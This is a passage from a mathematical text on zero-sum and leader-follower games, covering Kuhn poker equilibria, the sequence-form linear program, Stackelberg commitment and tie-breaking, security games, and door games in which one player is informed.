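The two ends of the family play quite differently. With $\gamma = 0$, player 1 never bets first, never bluffs, and calls with a 2 one time in three. With $\gamma = 1$, player 1 always bets a 3, bluffs with a 1 one time in three, and calls with a 2 two times in three. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

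| Player 1's card, player 2's card | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1 | $-1/3 - \eta$ |
| 1, 3 | −1 | −4/3 |
| 2, 1 | $1 - \xi$ | 1 |
| 2, 3 | −4/3 | −5/3 |
| 3, 1 | $1 + \xi$ | 1 |
| 3, 2 | 1 | $1 + \eta$ |
| **Sum** | **−1/3** | **−1/3** |

Dividing by six gives −1/18 in both columns. For $\gamma = 0$, player 2's bluffs gain a little when player 1 holds a 2 and lose the same amount when player 1 holds a 3. For $\gamma = 1$, the gains and losses from player 2's calls with a 2 balance in the same way.

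The plans set aside as poor still need checking. Against $\xi = \eta = 1/3$, player 1's best plans are worth −1 with a 1, −1/3 with a 2 and 7/6 with a 3. Betting at once with a 2 is worth −1/2, and calling with a 1 is worth −3/2. The average of the three best results is again −1/18, so none of the 27 policies does better. The linear program below includes the matching check for player 2.

The family of equilibria depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for an ante of 1 and a bet of $b$. Player 1 must always bet a 3 immediately if $b$ is below 1, must never do so if $b$ is between 1 and 2, and is free to choose only at $b = 1$. The value changes continuously with $b$. It is −1/60 at $b = 1/2$, −1/18 at $b = 1$ and −1/28 at $b = 3/2$. For bets of 2 or more, the value is 0 and the players no longer need to randomise.

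### Why the equilibria agree

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, remarked that any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expectations. The proof takes one line. Let $u(x, y)$ be the payoff to player 1, who maximises it while player 2 minimises it, and let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ both be equilibria. Then

$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y).$$

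The first inequality holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$, and the second because $y'$ is a best response to $x'$ and so minimizes the payoff. The third and fourth follow in the same way with the equilibria exchanged. The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal.

The middle terms also show that the policies are interchangeable. Against $y'$, the most that player 1 can get is $u(x', y')$, and $x$ gets that much, so $x$ is a best response to $y'$. Against $x$, the least that player 2 can concede is $u(x, y)$, and $y'$ concedes no more. The pair $(x, y')$ is therefore an equilibrium too. Two opponents can each compute an equilibrium policy independently and the resulting pair will be an equilibrium, so in Kuhn poker player 1 can pick any $\gamma$ without telling player 2.

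Equal values alone would not guarantee this. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an example in which two players each get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. Both ways of matching are equilibria with the same payoff, but if the players follow different equilibria, each loses 10. Team games can also have equilibria with different values, as the door game did.

With general rewards, the second step of the chain fails because $y'$ maximises player 2's own reward, which puts no limit on what player 1 gets. The chain also fails with more than two players, even if all the rewards sum to zero. For example, suppose the stag hunt has a third player, a banker who makes no choices and pays out whatever the hunters win. The rewards now sum to zero, but the banker loses 8 in one equilibrium and 4 in another. So a three-player zero-sum game can have every difficulty of a two-player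 game with general rewards.

Some three-player games have only one equilibrium. Nash solved a poker game of this kind, in which the players expect −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243. But a three-player version of Kuhn poker with a fourth card has a family of equilibria in which the second player always loses 1/48 per hand but can shift winnings between the other two by changing one probability.

### Why there is a value at all

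The proof compares equilibria but does not show that any exist. Whether they do depends on two numbers. The lower value is the most that player 1 can guarantee, $\max_x \min_y u(x, y)$, and the upper value is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1, $\min_y \max_x u(x, y)$. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, and the game has a value when they are equal.

If the players cannot randomise, the payoff player 1 can guarantee can be far below the payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. In matching pennies, introduced earlier, player 1 must match an opponent's coin for a stake of 1. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) models this as a POSG with two steps, in which player 1 chooses first, the state stores the choice, and player 2 chooses without seeing it. A deterministic player 1 can guarantee only −1, and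 a deterministic player 2 can hold player 1 only to 1. No deterministic pair is an equilibrium, because the loser would always switch. In Kuhn poker, the corresponding values are −1/6 and 1/6.

A game with a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations gives each player finitely many deterministic policies. Raghavan explains in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that such a game reduces to one in which each player makes a single move, choosing a plan for the entire game. The reduced game is a table of numbers, with player 1's plans as rows and player 2's as columns. The minimax theorem states that the maximin and minimax values of any finite table are equal if both players may choose their plans by lottery. According to Wiggers and colleagues, this holds because the lotteries form a closed, bounded and convex set and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

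Nash's proof that equilibria exist gives the theorem as a special case. Start from any pair of lotteries. For each deterministic policy $k$ of a player, let $\varphi_k$ be the amount by which switching to it would improve on that player's current expectation, or 0 if it would not. Then shift weight towards the improvements:

$$s_k' = \frac{s_k + \varphi_k}{1 + \sum_j \varphi_j}.$$

This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair of lotteries unchanged. At that pair, each player gives positive weight to some policy that does no better than the player's average, so its $\varphi_k$ is 0. If any of the player's other $\varphi_j$ were positive, that policy's weight would shrink. The weights don't change, so every $\varphi_j$ is 0 and neither player can improve. At such an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, player 1 can guarantee at least $u(x^*, y^*)$ and player 2 can hold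 player 1 to at most that amount, so the lower and upper values are equal.

Player 1 can play Kuhn poker by using a lottery to choose one of 27 complete plans. By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall, who forgets nothing, can instead randomise one step at a time. At each private history, the player chooses each action with its conditional probability under the lottery, given the plans that agree with the player's own moves so far. The two methods produce the same distribution over plays against any opponent. In the poker paper, one equilibrium lottery gives a third each to three plans: never bluff and fold a 2, never bluff and call with a 2, or bluff and call with a 2. Another gives two thirds to the second plan and one third to bluffing and folding a 2. All of these plans always bet a 3, and both lotteries lead to $\alpha = 1/3$, $\beta = 2/3$ and $\gamma = 1$. Converting Kuhn's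 twelve basic lotteries for player 1 in this way gives only seven distinct points on the one-parameter family.

Memory is essential here. Suppose a player names heads or tails twice and wins 1 if both answers are the same and differ from an opponent's hidden guess. Choosing "heads twice" or "tails twice" with equal probability wins half the time. A player who forgets the first answer and must randomise each answer separately can guarantee only 1/4. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) studies a model so general that a value may not exist, and gives a dynamic program that bounds the lower and upper values. The paper proves that a value exists if one player has complete information.

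### The sequence-form program

A linear program can solve the table of master plans, but the table is far larger than the game. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided it in the 1990s with the sequence form, which I. V. Romanovskii had anticipated in a Soviet paper of 1962. A sequence is a private history followed by the player's next action. Its weight is the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses the actions in it, leaving out chance and the opponent. A player 1 who holds a 2 has weights that satisfy

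$$x_{\text{bet}} + x_{\text{pass}} = 1, \qquad x_{\text{pass, fold}} + x_{\text{pass, call}} = x_{\text{pass}}.$$

Dividing the last weight, $x_{\text{pass, call}}$, by $x_{\text{pass}}$ recovers the probability of calling. Using weights makes the expected payoff linear in each player's variables, whereas writing it with step-by-step probabilities introduces products of those probabilities. In Kuhn poker, each player has 13 sequences, counting the empty one, and the payoff table has 30 entries that matter, one per possible play, compared with 1,728 entries in the table of master plans.

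To find player 1's best guarantee, the program also has to represent player 2's best response. It does so with one number per private history at which player 2 acts. In Kuhn poker there are six, one for each card after a pass and after a bet, and each can be no larger than player 1's payoff from either of player 2's two actions there, counted with the probability of getting there. Player 2 picks the smaller payoff, so maximising the sum of the six numbers maximises the guarantee. In general, with $A$ as the payoff table and $E$, $e$, $F$ and $f$ encoding the rules for the two players' weights, the program is

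$$\max_{x,\,q}\; f^{\top} q \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ex = e,\; x \ge 0,\; F^{\top} q \le A^{\top} x.$$

For the two ends of Kuhn's family, the six numbers are:

| Player 2's card | Pass, $\gamma = 0$ | Bet, $\gamma = 0$ | Pass, $\gamma = 1$ | Bet, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1/9 | 2/9 |
| 3 | −7/18 | 0 | −7/18 | −1/9 |

Each set adds up to −1/18. Each entry accounts for everything player 2 could do, including the plans set aside as poor, so this completes the check that both policies are equilibrium policies.

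The program's size is linear in the number of positions in the game tree, and solvers need only polynomial time in that size. Programmers have used it on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions. For POSGs, the obstacle is the tree itself, which Wiggers and colleagues call huge because it has a branch for every possible sequence of states, joint actions and joint observations. With two actions and two observations, a player has 349,525 private histories over ten steps, and each further step adds four times as many new histories as the one before. That is still far fewer than the $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies. For larger games, according to Delage and colleagues, the main alternative is to improve the policies over many rounds of simulated play, and some systems that do this have beaten top human players at no-limit hold'em. Their own method uses value functions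 over occupancy states, which are introduced later with the competitive tiger problem.

### Playing against a weak opponent

An equilibrium policy protects against the worst opponent, but it may gain nothing when the opponent is weak. Suppose player 2 never bluffs and never calls with a 2. Every policy in player 1's family still loses 1/18 per hand. Player 1 could instead win 1/6 per hand by bluffing with every 1 and folding every 2. But an opponent who noticed could bluff with every 1 and call with every 2, and player 1 would then lose 1/2 per hand. The exploitability of this policy is the difference between −1/18 and −1/2, or 4/9.

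Larger blunders do cost player 2 something, and here the members of the family differ:

- If player 2 calls every bet with a 1, the policy with $\gamma = 1$ wins 1/9 per hand, because its bets with a 3 now earn 2 from that card. The policy with $\gamma = 0$ never bets first, so it still loses 1/18.
- If player 2 bets every 2 after a pass, the results are the other way round, since only a player 1 who passes with a 3 can punish it.

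With $\gamma = 1/2$, player 1 wins 1/36 in either case. The value is a reason to choose an equilibrium strategy from the family, but a player who knows which mistakes to expect has reason to prefer a particular one.

Being a best response is also a weaker property than being an equilibrium policy. Delage and colleagues show this with matching pennies. If player 1 chooses by tossing a fair coin, every choice by player 2 is worth 0, so a planner who looks only at the second step could have player 2 always play heads. This is a bad policy over the whole game, because player 1 could switch to heads and win every round. An algorithm that solves a game in pieces must therefore account for how the opponent could have deviated in earlier pieces.

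### Infinite horizons

An infinite game with discounting still has a value. By the earlier truncation bound, cutting the game off late enough changes its lower and upper values by as little as we like. These values are equal in the truncated game, so they are also equal in the infinite one. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, takes the existence of discounted values as known, even when the players receive private signals.

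If the players care only about their long-run average payoff, a value may not exist. *On values of repeated games with signals* (Gimbert, Renault and colleagues, 2014) describes a game, due to Eran Shmaya, in which two players who observe nothing each decide when to stop. Whoever stops later gains 1/2 on average at the other's expense, but a player who never stops loses 1/2 if the other does. If both stop together or neither does, the result is 0. Each player therefore wants to stop after the other, but there is no last step at which to stop. However player 1 randomizes, there is some step after which player 1 will almost certainly not stop, and player 2 can wait until then to stop. Player 1 can therefore guarantee only −1/2, while player 2 can guarantee only that player 1 gets at most 1/2. A gap remains, from −1/2 to −1/6, in a related game where player 2 sees the state and all past actions.

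The difficulty comes from the parts of each other's play that the players cannot see. Gimbert and colleagues prove that if both players receive the same signals, and these include the actions, a value exists for essentially any way of scoring an infinite play, including the long-run average. Saha (2014), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Partial Information and Average Payoff*, also assumes shared observations and allows infinitely many states. The paper shows that the average-payoff game has a value, and both players have optimal policies, if a stability condition keeps returning the state to a bounded region.

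Even with shared signals, the infinite game may not be a limit of discounted ones. Ziliotto built a game with seven states and two actions per player in which the players take turns and see the payoffs. Each discounted version has a value, but these values do not converge as the players become more patient, which disproved a conjecture by Jean-François Mertens. The length of a time step matters too. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) gives a game of this kind in which the values do not converge when each step lasts one unit of time, but do converge when the steps shrink towards zero as the players become more patient. This difference cannot arise if the players see the state.

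## A two-by-two game in which commitment pays

In the door game, announcing a policy never changed what the leader could get. In the next game the announcement itself earns the leader something. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used it in a 2006 paper on computing the best policy to commit to. There is one step and nothing is hidden. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's reward first:

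| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. It gives the leader 2 instead of 1 against Left, and 4 instead of 3 against Right. The follower's best response to Up is Left, so (Up, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, so she picks Right and the leader gets 3. Down gives the leader less than Up in each column, but committing to it moves the follower to the column that is better for the leader.

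The leader does better still by committing to a random strategy. If the leader plays Up with probability $x$, the follower expects $x$ from Left and $1 - x$ from Right, so she prefers Right when $x < 1/2$. The leader's expected reward is $3 + x$ if the follower plays Right and $1 + x$ if she plays Left, so the leader wants the largest $x$ for which she still plays Right. At $x = 1/2$ the follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader's expected reward is 3.5.

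Part of the leader's gain comes from the follower, who gets 1 both in the Nash equilibrium and when the leader commits to Down, but only 0.5 at the even mixture.

As in the door game, the leader must hide the outcome of the draw. A leader who tossed a coin and announced the result would get 2 after Up and 3 after Down, or 2.5 on average.

### One linear program per follower action

The reasoning above extends to any payoff matrix. Let $L_{ij}$ and $F_{ij}$ be the leader's and the follower's rewards when the leader plays $i$ and the follower plays $j$. For each follower action $j$, one looks for the best commitment among those to which $j$ is a best response:

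$$\max_{x}\; \sum_i x_i L_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i F_{ij} \ge \sum_i x_i F_{ik} \text{ for every } k, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program because, once $j$ is fixed, both players' rewards are linear in the leader's probabilities. If no commitment makes $j$ a best response, the program is infeasible and we ignore $j$. The program with the highest optimum gives the leader's value and a policy that attains it.

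The two-by-two game has two programs, one for each follower action. For Left, the leader maximises $2x + (1 - x) = 1 + x$ subject to $x \ge 1 - x$, so $x$ is at least 1/2. The optimum is $x = 1$, with a reward of 2. For Right, the leader maximises $4x + 3(1 - x) = 3 + x$ subject to $1 - x \ge x$, so $x$ is at most 1/2. The optimum is $x = 1/2$, with a reward of 3.5. This is the larger reward, so the leader commits to $x = 1/2$.

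The method takes polynomial time in the size of the matrix. It solves one linear program per follower action, each with one variable per leader action and one comparison per alternative response, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Letchford (2013) observes in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* that we cannot expect to avoid linear programming altogether, because zero-sum games are a special case of optimal commitment and solving them is equivalent to linear programming. Nash equilibria are much harder to compute when the rewards are general. Finding any equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which researchers consider strong evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

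The method also requires the follower to have a single action as a best response. She always has one when she maximises her expected reward, but may not if she dislikes risk, because she may then strictly prefer to hedge by mixing two actions. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, proves that even approximating the leader's best commitment is NP-hard with such followers.

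### Why several steps make it harder

The method also works on the matrix of complete policies for a game with several steps, but, as with Kuhn poker, that matrix is far larger than the game. The four-step broadcast game would require 32,768 linear programs, each with 32,768 variables.

Working directly on the game tree avoids building the matrix, and is fast for some trees. Letchford's thesis includes an algorithm, from a 2010 paper with Conitzer, for two players who take turns, see every move, and face no chance events. It works backward from the ends of the game and records, at each node, the pairs of rewards the leader can bring about by committing to a strategy from that node on. At a leader node, the leader can randomize between two branches, which adds the line segments joining their pairs. At a follower node, a pair is kept only if it gives the follower at least as much as she could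 get on any other branch if the leader committed to minimizing her reward there. With $n$ decision nodes and $m$ endings, the running time grows in proportion to $nm^2$.

Chance events are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Letchford proves this by building a game around the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. For example, one item might have value 5 and weight 3, and two others value 3 and weight 2 each, with a limit of 4.

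- The follower first decides whether to stop, which costs her 4 and gives the leader nothing, or to continue.
- If she continues, chance picks one of the three items with equal probability.
- For an item with value $v$ and weight $w$, she can give the leader $3v$ at a cost of $3w$ to herself, or pass the move to the leader.
- The leader then either lets her off or makes her lose $3w$, and gets nothing in either case.

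If the leader has committed to making her lose $3w$ on an item, she is indifferent and, by the tie-breaking rule, hands over $3v$. If the leader has made no such threat, she passes and loses nothing. Averaged over the three draws, the leader's reward is the total value of the items with a threat, and the follower's loss is their total weight. She continues only if that weight is at most 4. Threatening her on the first item alone gives the leader 5, and threatening her on the other two gives 6. Threatening her on all three makes her stop, and the leader gets 0.

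The problem is hard because the follower's decision at the top depends on the sum of everything the leader has committed to below, so the leader cannot settle the branches one at a time. In trees like this one, where the players take turns and see every move, algorithms can still approximate the best commitment to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. Letchford also proves that the problem is NP-hard without chance events if the players cannot see each other's moves. A POSG usually has both chance events and hidden moves.

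### What happens at the tie

The value of 3.5 depends on a follower who is indifferent and happens to choose Right. If she chose Left, the leader would get 1.5. The table shows how the outcome changes around this point:

| Probability of Up | Follower's best response | Her margin over the other action | Leader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | Right | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.49 | Right | 0.02 | 3.49 |
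| 0.5 | Either | 0 | 3.5 or 1.5 |
| 0.51 | Left | 0.02 | 1.51 |
| 1 | Left | 1 | 2 |

Unlike an SSE, a weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the leader maximises the worst reward over the follower's best responses. In this game the leader can still get arbitrarily close to 3.5 by choosing $x$ slightly below $1/2$. No commitment attains 3.5, however, because the reward rises as $x$ approaches $1/2$ from below but drops to 1.5 at $x = 1/2$. The game therefore has an SSE but no weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

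Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that the two tie-breaking rules give the leader the same value in generic games (all but a negligible set of payoff matrices). The door game with the constructed follower is an exception when the treasure and the tiger are equally likely. The follower's reward does not depend on the leader's action, so the leader cannot break her tie by changing policy, and the two rules give different values.

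Sinha gives a subtler exception with the same follower rewards as the two-by-two game. The leader gets a reward in one of two equally likely circumstances if the follower plays Left, and in the other if the follower plays Right. A cautious leader does best when the follower chooses by tossing a coin, and a coin toss is one of the follower's best responses when the leader commits to the even mixture. But under any other commitment the follower plays one action for certain, so no nearby commitment leads to even an approximate coin toss.

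Even where the two values agree, the commitment that attains the strong value may be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, define an SSE as unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader less. They show that if the follower's rewards are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure or unstable. If the follower's rewards are random too, a pure optimum is stable with probability one.

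The proof divides the leader's commitments into regions with flat sides, one for each follower action, where that action is a best response. Here the regions are the interval from 0 to 1/2 for Right and from 1/2 to 1 for Left. The leader's reward is linear on each region, so the best commitment lies at a corner, which is either a pure action or a point where the follower is indifferent between two responses. A commitment at such a point of indifference is stable only if the leader is also indifferent between them, which has probability zero when the rewards are random. In this game, the leader would be indifferent at the even mixture only if its rewards in the two columns had equal sums, but the sums are 3 and 7.

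In a zero-sum game, whenever the follower is indifferent, the leader is too. All SSEs of such games are therefore stable, so the random policy in the door game with opposed rewards needed no tie-breaking rule.

Bulinski and colleagues also show that if the leader's rewards are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is random and the leader loses at most $\Delta$ from a bad tie is no more than a constant times $\Delta / W$. In the two-by-two game, the leader loses 2 from a bad tie.

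A leader can protect itself by moving $x$ away from the tie. If $x$ is below 1/2, the follower prefers Right by a margin of $1 - 2x$ and the leader's reward is $3 + x$, so each extra 0.1 of margin lowers the reward by 0.05. A leader who expects the follower to overlook differences smaller than 0.2 would choose $x$ just under 0.4 and give up slightly more than 0.1. That seems a small sacrifice to avoid the risk of losing 2, but readers can't see this trade-off if the value of 3.5 is reported without its margin.

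### Is it a Nash equilibrium?

Cunha and colleagues describe every SSE as a Nash equilibrium. If they mean an equilibrium of the original game, the two-by-two game is a counterexample. Right is a best response to the even mixture, but the even mixture is not a best response to Right, because the leader would get 4 by switching to Up. The pair (Down, Right) fails for the same reason. The only Nash equilibrium gives the leader 2, which is less than the leader gets by committing, so no choice of policies makes the description true here.

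The SSE is a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which the leader moves first by choosing $x$ and the follower's strategy is a rule that assigns a response to each $x$. Suppose her rule is to play Right if $x$ is at most 1/2 and Left otherwise. The leader can do no better than $x = 1/2$ against this rule, and the follower cannot gain by changing the rule when $x = 1/2$.

This larger game has other Nash equilibria. If the follower's rule is always to play Left, the leader's best choice is Up, which gives the leader 2, and Left is a best response to Up. Playing Left after a commitment to Down would lower the follower's payoff by 1, but she never has to do it because the leader never commits to Down. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means the follower's rule must be a best response to every commitment, including those the leader does not make.

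Subgame perfection also determines how the follower must break the tie. Her rule must prescribe Right below 1/2 and Left above it, which leaves open only her response at exactly 1/2. If she did not play Right with certainty there, the leader would have no best commitment, because moving closer to 1/2 from below would always be slightly better. An equilibrium therefore exists only if she breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and its value is 3.5. This justifies the tie-breaking rule better than an appeal to the follower's goodwill.

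### What commitment guarantees

The SSE value is at least the leader's reward in every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the leader can commit to the policy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium policy is then one of her best responses, and she plays either that policy or another best response that gives the leader at least as much. In the two-by-two game, the SSE value is therefore at least 2.

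von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extend the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends to each player their own part. A short argument shows why the SSE value is at least as high. When the follower receives the recommendation to play $j$, she can infer certain probabilities for the leader's action, and $j$ is a best response to them. The leader could commit to those probabilities directly. The leader's reward in the correlated equilibrium is an average over the recommendations, so at least one of these commitments is worth as much as the average.

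With other tie-breaking rules, the guarantee applies to the set of possible rewards as a whole. von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that the leader's equilibrium rewards after commitment form an interval, which is a single number in generic games. The door game with the constructed follower is again the exception. When the treasure and the tiger are equally likely, the leader's rewards range from 0 to 1 with or without commitment, so a leader who commits can get 0 even though one Nash equilibrium gives the leader 1.

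The gain from commitment has no general limit. Adding 100 to the leader's reward in both cells of the Right column leaves the Nash value at 2 and raises the SSE value to 103.5.

Pure commitments do not have this guarantee, since a player who announces a single choice in rock-paper-scissors loses. According to von Stengel and Zamir, most of the conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

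### What commitment requires

These results assume that the leader keeps to the announced policy, that the follower sees it, and that the leader knows the follower's rewards. Each assumption matters in the two-by-two game.

Once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would rather play Up. If the follower expects this, she plays Left and the leader's payoff falls back to 2. A random commitment is especially hard to verify, because a single Up is consistent with an even mixture. The follower would need to watch many rounds, or the leader would need to let a device or institution that the follower trusts make the draw.

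Commitment can pay even if the follower does not always observe it. Suppose that the follower sees the leader's probabilities with probability $s$ and otherwise has to guess. If the leader keeps to the even mixture and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader's reward is 3.5. If the leader instead plays Up when the follower expects the mixture, the follower plays Left if she sees this and Right if she does not, so the leader's average reward is $4 - 2s$. Keeping to the mixture is therefore at least as good when $s$ is 1/4 or more. When $s$ is smaller, a follower who has not seen the probabilities should expect Up, and the leader gets 2.

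Errors about the follower's rewards can hurt the leader because the best commitment leaves the follower indifferent between Left and Right. If the follower's reward for (Up, Left) is 1.05 instead of 1, she strictly prefers Left at the even mixture and the leader gets 1.5. A leader who knows only that this reward is between 1 and 2 can play Up with probability 1/3, which makes Right a best response throughout the range and secures about 3.33. Such worst-case planning is easy with one unknown reward, but Letchford proves that it is NP-hard when each of the follower's rewards may have its own range. Maximising the leader's average reward over a list of possible followers with known probabilities is also NP-hard.

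A follower who is easier to please is not necessarily better for the leader. Bulinski and colleagues disprove a conjecture that the leader never loses if the follower cares only about reaching some minimum reward. An example of their construction is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An ordinary follower plays Right if the leader plays Up at most half of the time, so an even mixture gives the leader 3. A follower who only wants a reward of at least 1 always gets it from Left. If the leader plays Up with any positive probability, she strictly prefers Left, because Right might give her 0. Against this follower, the leader can do no better than commit to Down and get 2.

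### Security games

Security is the main application of leader-follower games. The leader is a defender with too few guards to protect every target, and the follower is an attacker who can study the patrols before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport began using the ARMOR program in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in 2009 to assign marshals to international flights, and the Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in 2011.

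The defender often does not know whether the attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a condition under which the defender does not need to know. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every SSE policy of the defender is also a Nash equilibrium policy.

In a small example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 2 from hitting A and 1 from hitting B if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses 1 if an unguarded target is hit. Guarding A with probability 2/3 makes the attacker indifferent, since attacking either target then gives an expected gain of 2/3. This is the best commitment, because if the defender guarded A less, the attacker would hit A and succeed more often, and if the defender guarded A more, the attacker would switch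 to B. The defender also guards A with probability 2/3 in the only Nash equilibrium, where the attacker chooses each target with probability 1/2.

The defender can use the same schedule in the SSE and the Nash equilibrium, but the values differ. In the SSE the attacker breaks the tie by going for A, and the defender loses 1/3 on average. In the Nash equilibrium the defender loses 1/2, so the defender should not expect the SSE value from an attacker who has not watched the schedule.

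This result depends on both the condition and the assumption of one attack. According to Letchford, optimal commitments and Nash policies diverge if the attacker can hit several targets, and finding an optimal commitment becomes NP-hard, while a Nash equilibrium can still be found in polynomial time. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park, Sinha found that the attacker's attitude to risk also changed where the defender should send patrols, because more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets.

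## When one player sees everything: the informed door game and pursuit-evasion

In the original door game, neither player knew what was behind the door. In the informed version, player 2 looks before she chooses. Player 1 still knows only $p$, the probability of the treasure, and picks a probability $q$ of opening. The payoffs are as before: 1 if both listen, 0 if only one opens, 2 if both open and find the treasure, and −2 if both open and find the tiger. Player 2's policy now has two parts, one for when she sees the treasure and one for when she sees the tiger.

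Suppose that both players receive the payoff. If player 2 sees the treasure, listening yields $1-q$ and opening yields $2q$, and she picks the larger. If she sees the tiger, she listens, which yields $1-q$. The team therefore expects

$$p\max(1-q,\,2q) + (1-p)(1-q).$$

This is convex in $q$, so the best $q$ is 0 or 1. If player 1 listens, the team gets 1. If player 1 opens the door, the team gets 2 when the treasure is behind it and 0 when the tiger is, because player 2 never joins in opening the door on the tiger. The value is $\max(1, 2p)$.

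With opposed rewards, player 2 picks the smaller number on the treasure and opens on the tiger, so player 1 expects

$$p\min(1-q,\,2q) - 2q(1-p).$$

This equals $q(4p-2)$ up to $q = 1/3$ and falls as $q$ rises beyond that. Player 1 therefore listens if $p < 1/2$ and opens with probability 1/3 if $p > 1/2$, so the value is $\max(0, (4p-2)/3)$.

The constructed follower gets 1 for opening when the treasure is there, −1 for opening when the tiger is there and 0 for listening. Once she can look, she opens exactly when she sees the treasure. A leader who listens then gets 1 if the tiger is there and 0 otherwise, and a leader who opens gets 2 if the treasure is there and 0 otherwise, so the leader's value is $\max(1-p, 2p)$.

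| $p$ | Equal rewards: before | Player 2 informed | Opposed rewards: before | Player 2 informed | Constructed follower: before | Follower informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.615 | 0.533 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
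| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 | 2 |

Informing player 2 never hurts a team, but it may not help. At $p = 1/2$ the team gained 0.5 when both players learned the state, but it gains nothing when only player 2 does, because player 1 still has to choose without knowing the state. In the zero-sum game, informing player 2 lowers player 1's value only when $p$ is strictly between 1/2 and 1. In the leader-follower game, informing the follower can help or hurt the leader. At $p = 1/3$ the leader relied on the uninformed follower to listen, but the informed follower opens a third of the time and the leader gets nothing.

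### Why all three curves are convex

Before, the zero-sum curve was neither convex nor concave, and the leader's curve had a jump. Both defects are gone, for the same reason. Let $u(s, q, a^2)$ be player 1's expected payoff in state $s$. An uninformed opponent has to choose one action for the whole mixture of states, while an informed one chooses separately in each:

$$\min_{a^2} \sum_s b(s)\,u(s,q,a^2) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \sum_s b(s)\,\min_{a^2} u(s,q,a^2).$$

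The expression on the left is concave in the belief, as in the original door game. The expression on the right is linear, since each minimum is a number attached to a state. Maximising over $q$ then gives a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. In the zero-sum door game two lines are enough, one for $q = 0$ and one for $q = 1/3$.

For a team, the inner minimum becomes a maximum. For a leader, it becomes the leader's payoff from the follower's best response in that state. The constructed follower's best response in each state does not depend on $p$, so there is no longer a belief at which she switches.

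Cunha and colleagues prove this for all three classes. Their argument uses player 2's private occupancy state, which is the occupancy state conditioned on her private history. For a fixed policy of player 1, the value is linear in the distribution over these private occupancy states. The original door game had only one private occupancy state at the first step, so linearity did not help there. If player 2 sees the state and everything player 1 does and observes, her private occupancy state reduces to the state itself, and the distribution over private occupancy states is the ordinary belief.

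The argument holds for the starting belief in games of any length. It does not by itself give a step-by-step method for leader-follower games with general rewards, as the centipede game will show.

### The same door twice

When a game has more than one step, an informed player's actions can reveal what she knows. Suppose the players play the zero-sum game twice with the same door and $p = 0.9$. After the first round, player 1 learns whether player 2 opened the door, but not the payoff.

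In a single round, player 2's optimal rule is to open on the tiger, and to open on the treasure with probability $(2-p)/(3p)$, about 0.41. If she follows this rule and player 1 sees that she opened, the probability of the treasure falls from 0.9 to 0.79. If she listened, it rises to 1. Had her rule been to open only on the tiger, the sight of her opening would have lowered it to 0. So player 1 cannot update the belief from the observation alone. The update needs player 2's decision rule $\delta^2$ as well:

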